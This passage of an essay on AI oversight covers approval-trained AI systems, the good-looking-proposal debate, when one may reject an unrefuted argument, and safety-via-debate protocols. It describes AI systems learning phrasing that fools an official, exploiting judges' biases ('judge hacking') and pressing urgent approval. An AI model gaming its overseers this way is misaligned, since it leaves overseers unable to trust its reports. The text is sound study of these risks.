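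In the dam example, suppose that 1 per cent of the system's reports happen to describe the clay samples as "handled according to standard practice". The official approves 63 per cent of these reports and 60 per cent of the others, because the phrase makes her less likely to ask whether the samples were dry. If each round of training imitates the reports she approved in the previous round, the odds that a report contains the phrase are multiplied by 0.63/0.60 = 1.05 each round. After 100 rounds, 57 per cent of reports contain it. The system never needs to represent the official, her habits or the fact that the phrase misleads her.

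Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, took the concern seriously but was more optimistic. He expected the training process to be much less clever than the model it trained, so he thought the most worrying attacks would come from the model. He also expected training to change the model slowly, so an overseer assisted by an earlier version of the model could inspect it along the way and undo the changes that led to an attack. Dai answered that even a simple process with enough computing power could eventually find every possible attack.

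Gradual change gives the overseer more chances to look, but in the example each round makes the phrase only slightly more common. An inspector who finds the phrase as reassuring as the official does would see no reason to intervene. Hubinger accepted that his approach needs an overseer who is not too easy to exploit. A search for deceptive plans would not find the phrase, because there is no plan. Overseers would have to test the phrase's effect directly, for instance by comparing verdicts on reports that differ only in whether they include it.

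### Do good-looking arguments outnumber good ones?

In 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed in *A minimal viable product for alignment* that developers build AI systems to do research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. People would have to judge the systems' proposals. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that optimising for proposals that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. He and Paul Christiano then argued over whether writing a good proposal is easier than writing one that only looks good.

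Wentworth argued by counting the possible ten-page documents that a human evaluator would consider good alignment proposals. To actually be good, these proposals must also satisfy a further, complicated condition, and in such a large space each condition like this shrinks the number exponentially. If being good required just 20 more yes-or-no choices to come out right, only about one good-looking proposal in a million would be good.

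Christiano replied that the same argument would apply to people, implying that nearly everything they write to look like good alignment work is persuasive but bad. He thought this was only partly true. The argument's conclusion also stays the same however capable the evaluator is, unless the evaluator is nearly perfect, and he took this as a sign that the argument misses what matters. He agreed that fooling the evaluator is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but thought that good work soon becomes the easier way to win approval when the evaluation is long and well-informed critics point out flaws.

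Wentworth answered that people can observe their own thinking as they write, so they can trust the process as well as the result. A writer can also show that process to others, and a person would find it harder to fake a whole chain of reasoning than a conclusion. But an AI system might think so differently from people that faking humanlike reasoning would be easier for it than reasoning that way.

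The counting argument is probably right that there are many more ways to write a convincing report about a dam than a sound one. But a count gives a probability only if every document is equally likely, and neither people nor language models write documents at random. Engineers' reports are mostly sound because the engineers measured things and did the calculations. Christiano's point is that p, in the formula for accepted attempts, depends on how the writer works. If 20 per cent of proposals are good and the judge accepts 90 per cent of good ones and 1 per cent of bad ones, about 96 per cent of the accepted proposals are good. If only one proposal in a thousand is good, about 8 per cent of the accepted proposals are good.

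The result of the counting argument also depends on the judge's ability, so better evaluation can still help. In the second case, if she accepted 0.01 per cent of bad proposals instead of 1 per cent, the share of good proposals among those she accepts would rise from 8 to 90 per cent.

Christiano's comparison with human authors also has a weakness, because most engineers did not learn to write through thousands of rounds of selection for one official's approval. Such training can lower p and raise f at the same time by making persuasive errors more common. His point about long evaluations is more persuasive when critics can find the flaws, but it is an expectation about how hard two tasks are, and the exchange included no measurements to support it.

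Leike agreed that people would eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-written proposals from bad ones. He doubted that they could reject every bad one unaided, but was more hopeful about people assisted by AI. He also thought wrongly accepting a bad proposal was much worse than wrongly rejecting a good one, because developers can use more computing power to generate more proposals. Suppose again that one proposal in a thousand is good, and that a very strict judge accepts 9 per cent of the good proposals but only one in 100,000 of the bad ones. About 90 per cent of the proposals she accepts will be good, though she will judge roughly 10,000 for each one she accepts. These rates assume that nobody has selected the proposals to persuade her, and training on her verdicts would favour the rare bad proposals she accepts along with the good ones.

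## When it is reasonable to reject an argument one cannot refute

An official who knows that a system has searched for arguments she will accept has a reason to be suspicious before she reads a word. But suppose she reads the case for raising the water behind the dam, follows every step, and spends the rest of the day looking for a mistake without finding one. Can she still refuse to approve the report? The case against refusing is short:

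1. Every step of the argument seems right to her.
2. After a fair search, she has found no flaw.
3. If every step seems right and a fair search finds no flaw, she should accept the conclusion.
4. So she should accept that the dam is safe.

The first two premises describe her own state of mind, and she is unlikely to be wrong about them. If she refuses, she has to reject the third. Trick proofs show that it is at least sometimes false. Let a and b be the same number. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b², which factors into (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Dividing both sides by a − b leaves a + b = b. If a and b are both 1, this means 2 = 1, and subtracting 1 from both sides gives 1 = 0. The division is invalid because a − b is zero. A pupil who doesn't know that she can't divide by zero will find nothing wrong with the proof, but she should still believe that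 1 is not 0.

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl treats proofs like this one, and Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves, as uncontroversial cases in which people can know a conclusion is false without finding the flaw in the argument. He thinks people can also know the answers to some disputed questions in politics, religion and science when they cannot fault an opposing argument.

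### The case for refusing

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended rejecting arguments one cannot refute. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrote ancient history, and thought him obviously right. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously right, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Some were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted each other, since Noah's flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, so he decided to believe the professors and ignore further arguments on the subject, however good they sounded.

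His evidence was his own reaction to the books, so he didn't need to find a mistake in any of them. If five theories exclude one another and each seems practically proven, at least four of them are wrong. The official could test herself in the same way, by asking the system for one report arguing that the dam is safe and another arguing that it is not. If both convince her, the fact that a report convinces her is weak evidence that it is right.

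Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, supports a similar policy by comparing how often different methods give the right answer. An ordinary person who takes up a public controversy can adopt the view of most experts, weigh the arguments for herself, or suspend judgement. If one method is right 80 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and she can use only one, she should use the first, even if the second is her own judgement. Where the experts agree, her own assessment either matches theirs and gains her nothing, or differs from theirs and is probably wrong. Where they disagree, people better equipped than she is have failed to settle the question, so she should suspend judgement. Huemer thinks it is also risky for her to weigh her own impression alongside the experts' views, because people tend to give their own impressions too much weight.

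Huemer's advice doesn't necessarily favour believing the AI system, even though the system knows far more about dams than the official does. Trust should depend on a record of being right, and a system that learned from approval has mainly shown that it can win approval. Huemer makes an exception for experts who are more biased than ordinary people, and such a system may fall under it. The official would do better to ask independent dam engineers. If the question is too hard for them as well, Huemer advises suspending judgement, which in her case probably means leaving the water where it is.

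### The worry about dogmatism

Someone who is allowed to ignore arguments she can't answer may never find out that she is wrong. Saul Kripke turned this worry into a paradox in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published a version of it the next year. If someone knows that a claim is true, she knows that any evidence against it is misleading. In Harman's words, "I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading." So once she knows that a claim is true, she can ignore all future evidence against it.

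The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates how bad this would be. A driver knows that his car is in the car park. A reliable colleague reports seeing a car just like it being towed away. By Kripke's reasoning, the driver can dismiss the report, then a call from the towing company, and then the empty space where he left the car.

Harman replied that new evidence can change what a person knows. Before Doug speaks, the driver knows where his car is. Afterwards he may no longer know, and if so, he has no grounds for calling Doug's report misleading. Kripke saw that this reply does not cover someone who deliberately avoids hearing the evidence. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio added the case of evidence too weak to destroy knowledge. A person who hears it still knows it is misleading, yet it seems she should become slightly less confident.

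*The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone* (Simpson, 2024) disputes an earlier step. Elena knows she has an exam tomorrow because her teacher told her. She realises that if a trustworthy friend told her it was cancelled, she could not reasonably dismiss the news. So knowing about the exam does not put her in a position to know that all evidence against it is misleading.

Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, accepts the "unpalatable dogmatist conclusion", at least for some arguments. He adds that his advice is complete only for people who can work out whether they know that an argument is misleading. This is a large gap for an overseer, because an overseer who is wrongly certain that an argument is misleading will feel just as entitled to ignore it as one who is right.

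The encyclopedia's entry also describes an auditor who expects someone to hand him a biased list of facts. He can ignore the list because of what he knows about who drew it up, which he could know without having any view about the accounts. A judge can reject an argument for the same kind of reason. The official would be a dogmatist if she discounted only the conclusions she dislikes, so if she discounts the system's case for the dam because training selected it for her approval, she must apply the same discount to a case against the dam that training selected in the same way.

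### How far an argument should move a judge

The size of the discount depends on how easily the arguer can make a false claim convincing. A judge who has heard a compelling argument for a claim can use the formula for the share of accepted attempts that are right to calculate how confident she should be in the claim. Here p is the probability she gave the claim beforehand, a (in place of τ) is the share of true claims for which the arguer can find an argument she finds compelling, and b (in place of f) is the share of false ones. This assumes that the arguer presents such an argument whenever one exists.

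If a judge considers 1,000 claims that each have a 5 per cent chance of being true, about 50 will be true and 950 false. If the arguer can find compelling arguments for 95 per cent of the true claims and 5 per cent of the false ones, she will hear about 47.5 compelling arguments for true claims and the same number for false ones, so a compelling argument should raise her confidence in a claim from 5 per cent to 50. If the arguer can instead find compelling arguments for 90 per cent of the false claims, she will hear 855 for false claims and still only 47.5 for true ones, so her confidence should rise only to about 5.3 per cent. As with the clay samples, she has to consider how the arguer found the argument as well as its content.

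She often won't know which kind of arguer she is dealing with. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her confidence should rise to about 9.5 per cent, which is much nearer to 5.3 than to 50. This is because the less scrupulous arguer produces most of the compelling arguments, so hearing one is a sign that she is dealing with that kind. Alexander's refusal to change his mind is the limiting case in which a and b are equal, and he describes it as the correct Bayesian action.

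Fantl uses the same mathematics from the other direction. He writes M for "the argument is misleading" and AF for "the argument is apparently flawless", meaning that the judge finds each step compelling and can't expose a flaw after a reasonably long attempt. By Bayes' theorem,

P(M | AF) = P(AF | M) × P(M) / P(AF).

With the unscrupulous arguer, this is 0.90 × 0.95 / 0.9025, or about 94.7 per cent, down from 95. Fantl calls the general principle the "Inertness of Unsurprising Error". If a misleading argument would probably have looked flawless to her anyway, finding no flaw in it need not destroy her knowledge that its conclusion is false. He infers that an amateur can sometimes keep knowledge that an expert would lose, because a misleading argument is most likely to look flawless to someone who lacks training in its methods. Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether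 being an amateur makes it easier to keep such knowledge.

Fantl's claim applies only if the amateur has another basis for her belief that she can evaluate well. A pupil, for example, has excellent reasons to think that 1 is not 0. But if the official's 5 per cent is only a hunch about old dams, she still has only a hunch after rejecting the argument. Fantl also points out that confirmation bias leads people to find flaws in sound arguments against their views, so finding an apparent flaw may not help her much either.

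One objection is that the judge can consider the argument itself as well as the fact that it convinced her. Fantl answers with a case from the philosopher David Christensen. Someone solves a logic puzzle correctly, then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get such puzzles wrong nearly every time. She happens to be immune and her reasoning is perfect, but she should still become much less confident in her answer. Fantl thinks that learning one is a poor judge of a certain kind of argument can have much the same effect.

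The details of an argument still matter when the judge can check them in a way that the arguer's skill does not affect. Suppose the official sends someone to see whether the clay is wet. If this kind of check would cut b from 90 to 10 per cent by exposing most of the bad arguments, without eliminating any good ones, her confidence should rise to 33 per cent when the argument passes. An opponent could help in the same way by telling her which detail to check.

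### What distrust costs

A judge who stays at 5.3 per cent after every compelling argument will reject the 855 arguments for false claims, but also the 47 or 48 for true ones. Those true claims are the surprising ones that people build stronger AI systems to find. Alexander accepts a similar loss. He thinks that people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but also that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

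The thought experiment called Pascal's mugging shows where distrusting an argument one cannot refute is worth the drawbacks. A stranger asks for ten pounds and promises to use secret powers to save an enormous number of lives. Suppose the person he asks gives him one chance in 10²⁰ of telling the truth. If he promises to save 10³⁰ lives, handing over the money saves ten billion lives on average. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against this reasoning, and has never met anyone who lives by it.

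Staying close to one's starting probability does not defeat this argument, because it works from any fixed probability above zero if the stranger names a big enough number. But he can just as easily name a bigger one, so the victim can let her doubts grow with the number. If her probability that he can save N lives is c/N, for a small constant c, the expected number of lives saved is c, however large N is. If it falls only as fast as c/√N, the expected number is c√N, and a large enough promise still makes paying look worthwhile. The laws of probability do not require her doubts to grow fast enough to prevent this. She still has a practical reason to refuse, because a person who pays whenever the number is large will pay everyone who learns to say large numbers. An official should be equally wary of a system that urges her to approve a report at once on the grounds that delay carries a tiny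 risk of an unimaginable disaster. By refusing, she gives up little that she had good reason to expect.

The second example is a proof that if any truth is unknown, some truths can never be known. The logician Alonzo Church set it out in 1945. Suppose that p is true and nobody knows it. Then "p is true and nobody knows that p" is also true. To know this, someone would have to know p, but then the second half would be false. So nobody can know it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument seems to refute logical positivists and others who held that every truth is knowable, but many philosophers who already believed in unknowable truths still balk at it, only because it gets so large a result from so little.

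A judge who refuses every surprising conclusion from a skilled persuader would wrongly reject this proof too. The proof is short enough to check line by line, and its validity doesn't depend on whether Church wrote it or a machine found it by testing a million arguments on her. For longer proofs, she could use a program that checks formal logic. Suppose the program accepts one bad proof in a million, and a system tries 200 proofs of a claim she initially considers 5 per cent likely. Then b is about 0.0002, and if the system can prove 95 per cent of true claims, an accepted proof should make her more than 99 per cent confident. She still has to decide whether the premises are true and whether the formal statement means what she thinks it means, and a persuader could mislead her about either.

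### Philosophy and ethics

If the official wrongly approves the dam, it may leak, and engineers will then know that the report was bad. People who accept a bad moral argument may never get such a signal. A law student who commented on Alexander's essay gave the example of compulsory sterilisation in the United States, for which nearly everyone involved had convincing legal and scientific arguments. When the Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927, only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. Moral opinion has since changed, so most people now think he was right. No measurement could have shown the other eight justices that they had made a mistake.

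Deferring to experts is also harder when the argument is moral. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* argues that rationalisation, or reasoning towards a conclusion one already favours, may play a large role in philosophers' professional work and often makes them overconfident. If so, philosophers are less reliable judges of an AI system's moral arguments, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among engineers on a technical question.

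Wei Dai thinks this makes the whole problem of AI safety harder. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. People could solve the important ones in advance and program in the solutions, or they could solve metaphilosophy, the question of what makes philosophical reasoning good, so that AI systems could reason reliably about philosophy themselves.

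Christiano has instead favoured building corrigible systems, which help their users and accept correction from them. In the discussion of Dai's post, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued for this approach. He suggested that people could work on metaphilosophy with a corrigible system, and that this should be easier than working on it alone. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so a system that is bad at philosophy would be little help with it. He also worried that if such a system damaged its users' values along the way, probably nobody would undo the damage.

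They disagreed about how good at philosophy AI systems would be. Shah expected the systems to have roughly the same mixture of abilities as people, because developers would train them in a way that resembled how people developed. Dai thought developers would put more effort into technical skills, which sell better, and that philosophy has no equivalent of the experiments that keep technical work on course. He also asked how anyone would know whether a system that seemed good at philosophy was helping. Shah was optimistic partly because philosophical progress seems to have improved the world over the past few centuries. He conceded that this was not a very good argument, since people whose ancestors' values had been corrupted would not see the change as corruption.

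Dai's argument about checking seems stronger than Shah's. Shah's prediction about abilities could prove right, but people would still need some way to tell. Dai has since called philosophical difficulty an additional reason to pause or stop AI development.

A well-meaning system could also lead people to a lasting mistake. Suppose developers want an AI system to be good at moral philosophy, so they train it on the grades professional philosophers give its arguments. The system becomes very good at convincing philosophers, and in time nearly everyone else. It is not trying to take power or deceive anyone, but its ethical theory is wrong, and people may use the theory to design laws and institutions that later generations cannot easily undo. Developers could try to prevent this by penalising the system whenever judges approve its argument for a provably false conclusion. But the penalty would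 apply only to questions with provable answers, and what the system learned from them might not carry over to ethics.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on philosophy and change their values as a result, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. If such systems would reason better about ethics than people do, refusing to listen to them would preserve people's existing moral mistakes. However, people can test a system on moral questions whose answers they are already sure of, but the handover matters most where the system would overrule them. On those questions, nobody can measure what share of false conclusions the system could argue for convincingly. If the share were 5 per cent, a compelling argument could justify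 raising the probability of a moral claim from 5 per cent to about even odds, but if it were 90 per cent, the same argument should barely change anyone's confidence.

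## What debate assumes about its judge

A judge who hears only one side rarely knows how many false conclusions that side could have argued for convincingly. Debate might protect her anyway, because it rewards a second system for attacking the first one's case. The argument for debate has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If an answer is false, the case for it contains a flaw.
2. A capable opponent can find the flaw and point to it.
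3. The judge recognises the flaw once someone points to it.
4. So false answers lose, and debaters do best by being honest.

In a strictly deductive case, an argument for a false answer must contain a flaw, because valid reasoning from true premises can't reach a false conclusion. Cases built on evidence are harder. When a system shows the official six strong clay samples out of sixty, every statement it makes may be true even if its conclusion is false. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point that a debater has overstated.

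A flaw can also lie in how the steps of an argument fit together. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worry about arguments that define the same term differently in different places. One part of the dam report might say that the clay's strength exceeds a certain figure, meaning its strength when dry. Another part might say that a dam on clay of that strength will hold, meaning its strength when wet. Both statements could be true, so a judge who sees only one of them will find nothing wrong.

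Sometimes an argument has a flaw that neither debater can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol to limit the damage from these obfuscated arguments. But even a perfect opponent can only point out the flaw, and the judge still has to recognise it.

She also has to dismiss false accusations. Suppose that all 2,000 steps of a report are sound, but the official would wrongly reject one sound step in 1,000 if Bob attacked it. If her mistakes are independent and Bob can predict them, the report has an 86 per cent chance of containing at least one step he can use. Alice might convince the official by explaining the step, but if she can't, an honest report loses.

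### Perfect debaters and one small question

Irving and colleagues support the case for debate with a theorem from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require as they get larger. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one system can give H a proposed solution to check, H can settle problems in the class NP, such as whether any timetable meets a list of requirements. Debate adds replies to the solution, and replies to those replies. Alice has a winning strategy if

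∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In words, Alice can make a statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until H decides for her. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, perfect debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it would need an exponentially long time.

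The paper gives the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the upper half has only two, so he challenges that claim. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second claim. She claims one prime in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob challenges the last claim, and Alice has to name either 14 or 15 as prime. The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up at each step, then tests whether the number she named is prime. The same game takes about 100 rounds to settle how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits.

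Suppose the judge is right about every number except 91, which she thinks is prime although it equals 7 × 13. If Alice gives the true count of primes below 2¹⁰⁰, Bob can keep challenging whichever half contains 91 until no other number is left. Alice truthfully says 91 is not prime, the judge disagrees, and Alice loses. If Alice instead gives a count one too high and treats 91 as prime throughout, Bob can't beat her, so the judge's single mistake among about 10³⁰ numbers leads perfect debaters to settle on the wrong count.

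The theorem avoids this difficulty because a mathematician can choose H to suit the problem, but nobody can choose a human judge's abilities so freely. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies. They think the theorem indicates that above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited in practice only by the debaters' ability, and they leave experiments to determine whether people are above that threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, credits Irving and Askell (2019) with the idea that debate is useful only for judges with a minimum level of capability.

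A judge above the threshold would need to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits, or ones and zeros, a judge must inspect. In their cross-examination method, Alice writes down the result of every step in a long computation, and Bob can point to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the step's two inputs. For a computation with s steps, this takes at most about

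log₂(s) + 3

bits. If the dam report were a computation of this kind, 11 bits would be enough to pick out one of its 2,000 steps, and the official would inspect 14 bits in total. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that around 20 queries are enough for an input of a million bits.

An official who reads all 2,000 steps in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, but if Bob picks one step for her, she can spend the whole day on it. That helps with mistakes she makes from haste, but not if she has never learned that wet clay is weaker than dry clay. The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited ability and a judge who applies a fixed rule correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is an opaque system such as a language model, or when the protocol has to consult people about their values.

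### Does a contest of arguments favour the truth?

People don't judge by a fixed rule, so confidence in human judges has to come from what is known about how people reason. In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2021) found some encouragement in the work of Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who argue that people evolved explicit reasoning mainly to persuade others and to evaluate others' arguments. Their view predicts faults such as overconfidence in one's own claims, yet people have managed to reason about complex areas of science. Ngo took this as a sign that debate could favour truth even if the training incentives weren't quite right.

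He also expected AI debates to be more reliable than human ones. Strong debaters would catch small errors that human opponents miss, and developers could repeat a debate many times so that an honest debater's occasional mistake would matter less. He added that, to prevent a catastrophe, judges would only need to reason well enough to detect one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he thought Ngo had the evolutionary story wrong. He argued that nobody gains by producing a new kind of argument until other people can be swayed by it, so the ability to recognise good arguments must first have been useful for something else. If arguments had served only to persuade, he wrote, there would be no reason for the persuasive ones to help people build a spaceship. Ngo agreed about the spaceship, and explained that he meant a contest in which arguers tried to convince listeners, and listeners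 tried to tell more correct arguments from less correct ones.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that a system could search too hard for text that people rate highly. He imagined a system that writes sentences and a person who rates each one from 1 to 100. He argued that people's ability to recognise good arguments probably developed to withstand roughly as much pressure as human persuaders could apply. A system that gets higher ratings than a human writer could is searching harder than human persuaders do. He was nearly certain that a strong enough search would break the rater's judgement in ways nobody could predict. He compared this to early search engines, which ranked web pages by how often they contained a word such as "omelet". This worked until spammers started filling pages with the word.

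Ngo accepted this argument and said it was one reason to want debate, which might let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments. He expected debate to fail eventually too, but hoped people could first use it to find a better way of aligning AI systems. He said he had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified.

Ngo's evidence shows that people can get at the truth by arguing when the persuaders are about as clever as their listeners, but it doesn't show that they still can when the persuaders are much cleverer. Yudkowsky's rater hears from only one system and nobody answers it, so his example fits consultancy better than debate. In a debate, the honest side can search for persuasive replies too, so the outcome depends on which side gains more from searching.

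Suppose that a judge's scores for honest replies are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and her scores for lies have mean 0 and the same standard deviation. If each side offers one reply at random, the honest one scores higher 76 per cent of the time. If each side generates 200 replies and offers the one the judge would score highest, the honest side wins about 96 per cent of the time, so searching through more replies favours the truth. But if the scores for lies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, because some lies fool the judge badly and others are absurd, the honest side wins 67 per cent of the time with random replies and about 2 per cent of the time with the best of 200.

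Nobody in the exchange had evidence about which of these cases is closer to real debates, but two other commenters suggested what it might depend on. William_S proposed having people judge each step of an argument separately, as they can with a mathematical proof, whose steps needn't get harder as the proof gets longer. If arguments about other subjects can be divided in the same way, this should leave less room for lies that fool the judge badly. Charlie Steiner doubted that debate resembles Go. Everyone knows the rules of Go, and players need help only with finding good moves, but people's standards for a good argument may have built-in faults, and a search for winning arguments will look for those faults.

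### Errors in unknown places

AISI proposed a protocol in May 2025 for judges who have such faults. It assumes the error bound described earlier, that people answer wrongly on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ. Nobody needs to know which questions those are. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob also chooses a rule that selects questions making up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

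When the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her claim has support that survives every set of judge errors within the bound. If the judge's real errors are within that bound, they are one of the sets Bob could have chosen, so they can't make a false claim win.

The protection limits which cases Alice can win, because her evidence has to be spread over more questions than Bob can overwrite. If μ consists of a million equally common questions and ε is 1 per cent, Bob can overwrite 10,000 answers. If Alice's case depends on whether one clay sample was wet, he overwrites that answer and wins. If any one of 500 questions would be enough to show that the clay is strong, he can overwrite all 500 answers and still have 9,500 left.

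Wei Dai raised this worry with a different example, in which the judge always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. If Alice and Bob are debating one program, the judge's answers about it and related programs are a tiny fraction of all her possible answers, so Bob could overwrite every relevant one. Alice would then struggle to establish anything she couldn't prove on her own. A protocol that rejects so many true claims would be safe but not very useful.

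Dai also asked how anyone would choose ε, since many of the questions people want judges to answer have no known answers to check against. Irving, now at AISI, suggested two methods. If researchers knew μ, they could sometimes estimate ε using better answers from teams with more expertise and time. Alternatively, developers could increase ε until the debates stopped making progress on the task, then reduce it slightly. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing", but thought developers would have to set several safety parameters this way.

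Comparing judges with better-resourced teams would reveal the mistakes that expertise can correct, but not the ones that experts share. Tuning ε to the task measures only how much error the task can tolerate. If the task can tolerate at most 1 per cent and judges are wrong 3 per cent of the time, the protocol loses its guarantee, and tuning ε would not reveal this.

An estimate of ε that is correct for everyday questions may be wrong for the questions that trained debaters choose. Suppose the official is wrong about 10,000 of a million everyday questions, an error rate of 1 per cent. If training leads the debaters to settle their disputes with 500 questions, all from those 10,000, she will be wrong every time, even though her error rate on everyday questions is still 1 per cent.

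If the judge's error rate on everyday questions is ε, and the debaters make no question more than k times as common as it normally is, her error rate in debates is at most kε. With ε at 1 per cent, a fivefold increase allows an error rate of 5 per cent, and a hundredfold increase allows 100 per cent. In 2018, Irving and colleagues saw errors concentrate in a milder way when the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59 per cent with random pixels to 89 per cent when two debaters chose them. Its mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the lies that still succeeded in debates were mostly about 8s and 9s.

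Developers can always record which questions trained debaters ask, but they may know much less about the everyday distribution, μ. AISI's practical version of the protocol needs samples from μ because Bob's rule would be far too large to write down. Instead, it freezes a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after he has seen the question for debate. Cliff is asked separately about each question for the judge, and the samples are used to check that he doesn't overrule her too often. Cliff would have to think through much of the debate before it began, which AISI says could be very hard.

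*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) also gives Bob a way to reject fragile arguments. Suppose Alice defends a claim by saying most of the 99 published studies on it are correct and support it. If she says 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be misdescribed, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding one by checking a single study at random. If she says 50 do, a single error could reverse the majority, and he might have to check all 50. Under the new protocol, he can win by showing that her argument is this sensitive.

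In an argument with several levels, each study's support may rest on further claims. If Bob has at least a 1-in-4 chance of choosing a false claim at each of three levels, each attempt has at least a 1-in-64 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom. About 300 attempts give him a 99 per cent chance of catching Alice, even though a full tree with 99 branches at each level has 970,299 claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is then the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does.

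The judge still decides whether the claim the debate ends on is true, and the proof takes her answers as given. If every judge overlooks the same statistical mistake in 17 of the 66 studies, Bob can lead them to one of those studies and still lose. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate also treats human judgement as a black box that returns answers. They prove that no protocol of this kind can use substantially fewer queries than theirs, so reducing the number substantially would require assumptions about how people judge.

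### Would a jury help?

Irving and colleagues first suggest making up for weak judges by taking a majority vote among several people chosen at random. In theory, the group can meet the threshold even if no member does alone. As with the panel of 11 officials, this works only if the judges' errors are largely independent, and voting makes a wrong answer more likely on questions that each judge usually gets wrong.

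Suppose that 101 independent judges are each 60 per cent accurate on nine-tenths of everyday questions and 40 per cent accurate on the rest. Their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time on the first group and 2 per cent on the second, which raises average accuracy from 58 per cent to about 88. If the debaters steer every dispute to the second group, majority voting lowers accuracy from 40 per cent to about 2. The problem wouldn't be visible in the vote count, because the judges would typically split about 61 to 40 on both kinds of question.

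A jury is therefore most useful when debaters can't choose where to end the debate, or when most people are more often right than wrong about every question that could come up. Irving and colleagues suggest other remedies that could be combined with a jury, such as training the judges, giving more weight to judges who do well on independent tests, and identifying questions that people can't judge with confidence. Identifying those questions would be especially valuable here, since developers could then avoid using debate for them.

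### The judge in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI system that does AI research inside a company and could sabotage it, for example by producing false results. They make four main claims:

- Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
- Playing the game well means giving mostly correct answers.
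- The system will stay about as accurate once the company is using it.
- The remaining mistakes are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

The claim that good play in debate leads to correct answers assumes that judges are not systematically wrong about the final question in each line of debate. To defend the claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, M, that explores every argument and counterargument and has a judge settle each line. M would take far too long to run, so debate has to reproduce its results by following a single line. If judges are systematically wrong about the final questions, M gives wrong answers, and so does a debate that reproduces M perfectly.

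They expect random errors to cancel out over training, so the safety case needs a limit only on systematic ones. An AI model that imitates people would do most of the judging, so the case needs limits on both how far people's answers are from the truth and how far the model's answers are from people's. If people are wrong on 1 per cent of the questions and the model departs from their answers on another 1 per cent, the model could be wrong on 2 per cent.

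Researchers could test people's judgement with trial debates in mathematics, where they can check the answers, but the results might not carry over. In other subjects, they could check whether judges fall for known biases, but this would miss undiscovered ones. Buhl and colleagues leave open how low the rate of systematic error has to be. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. Their sketch makes this easier by excluding questions about values, and they suggest letting debaters block types of claim that people tend to get wrong.

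*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking", which it credits to another 2026 paper by Voudouris and colleagues, for cases where AI systems learn to exploit the prior beliefs, intuitions and biases that people rely on. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, debate training will produce judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the debaters.

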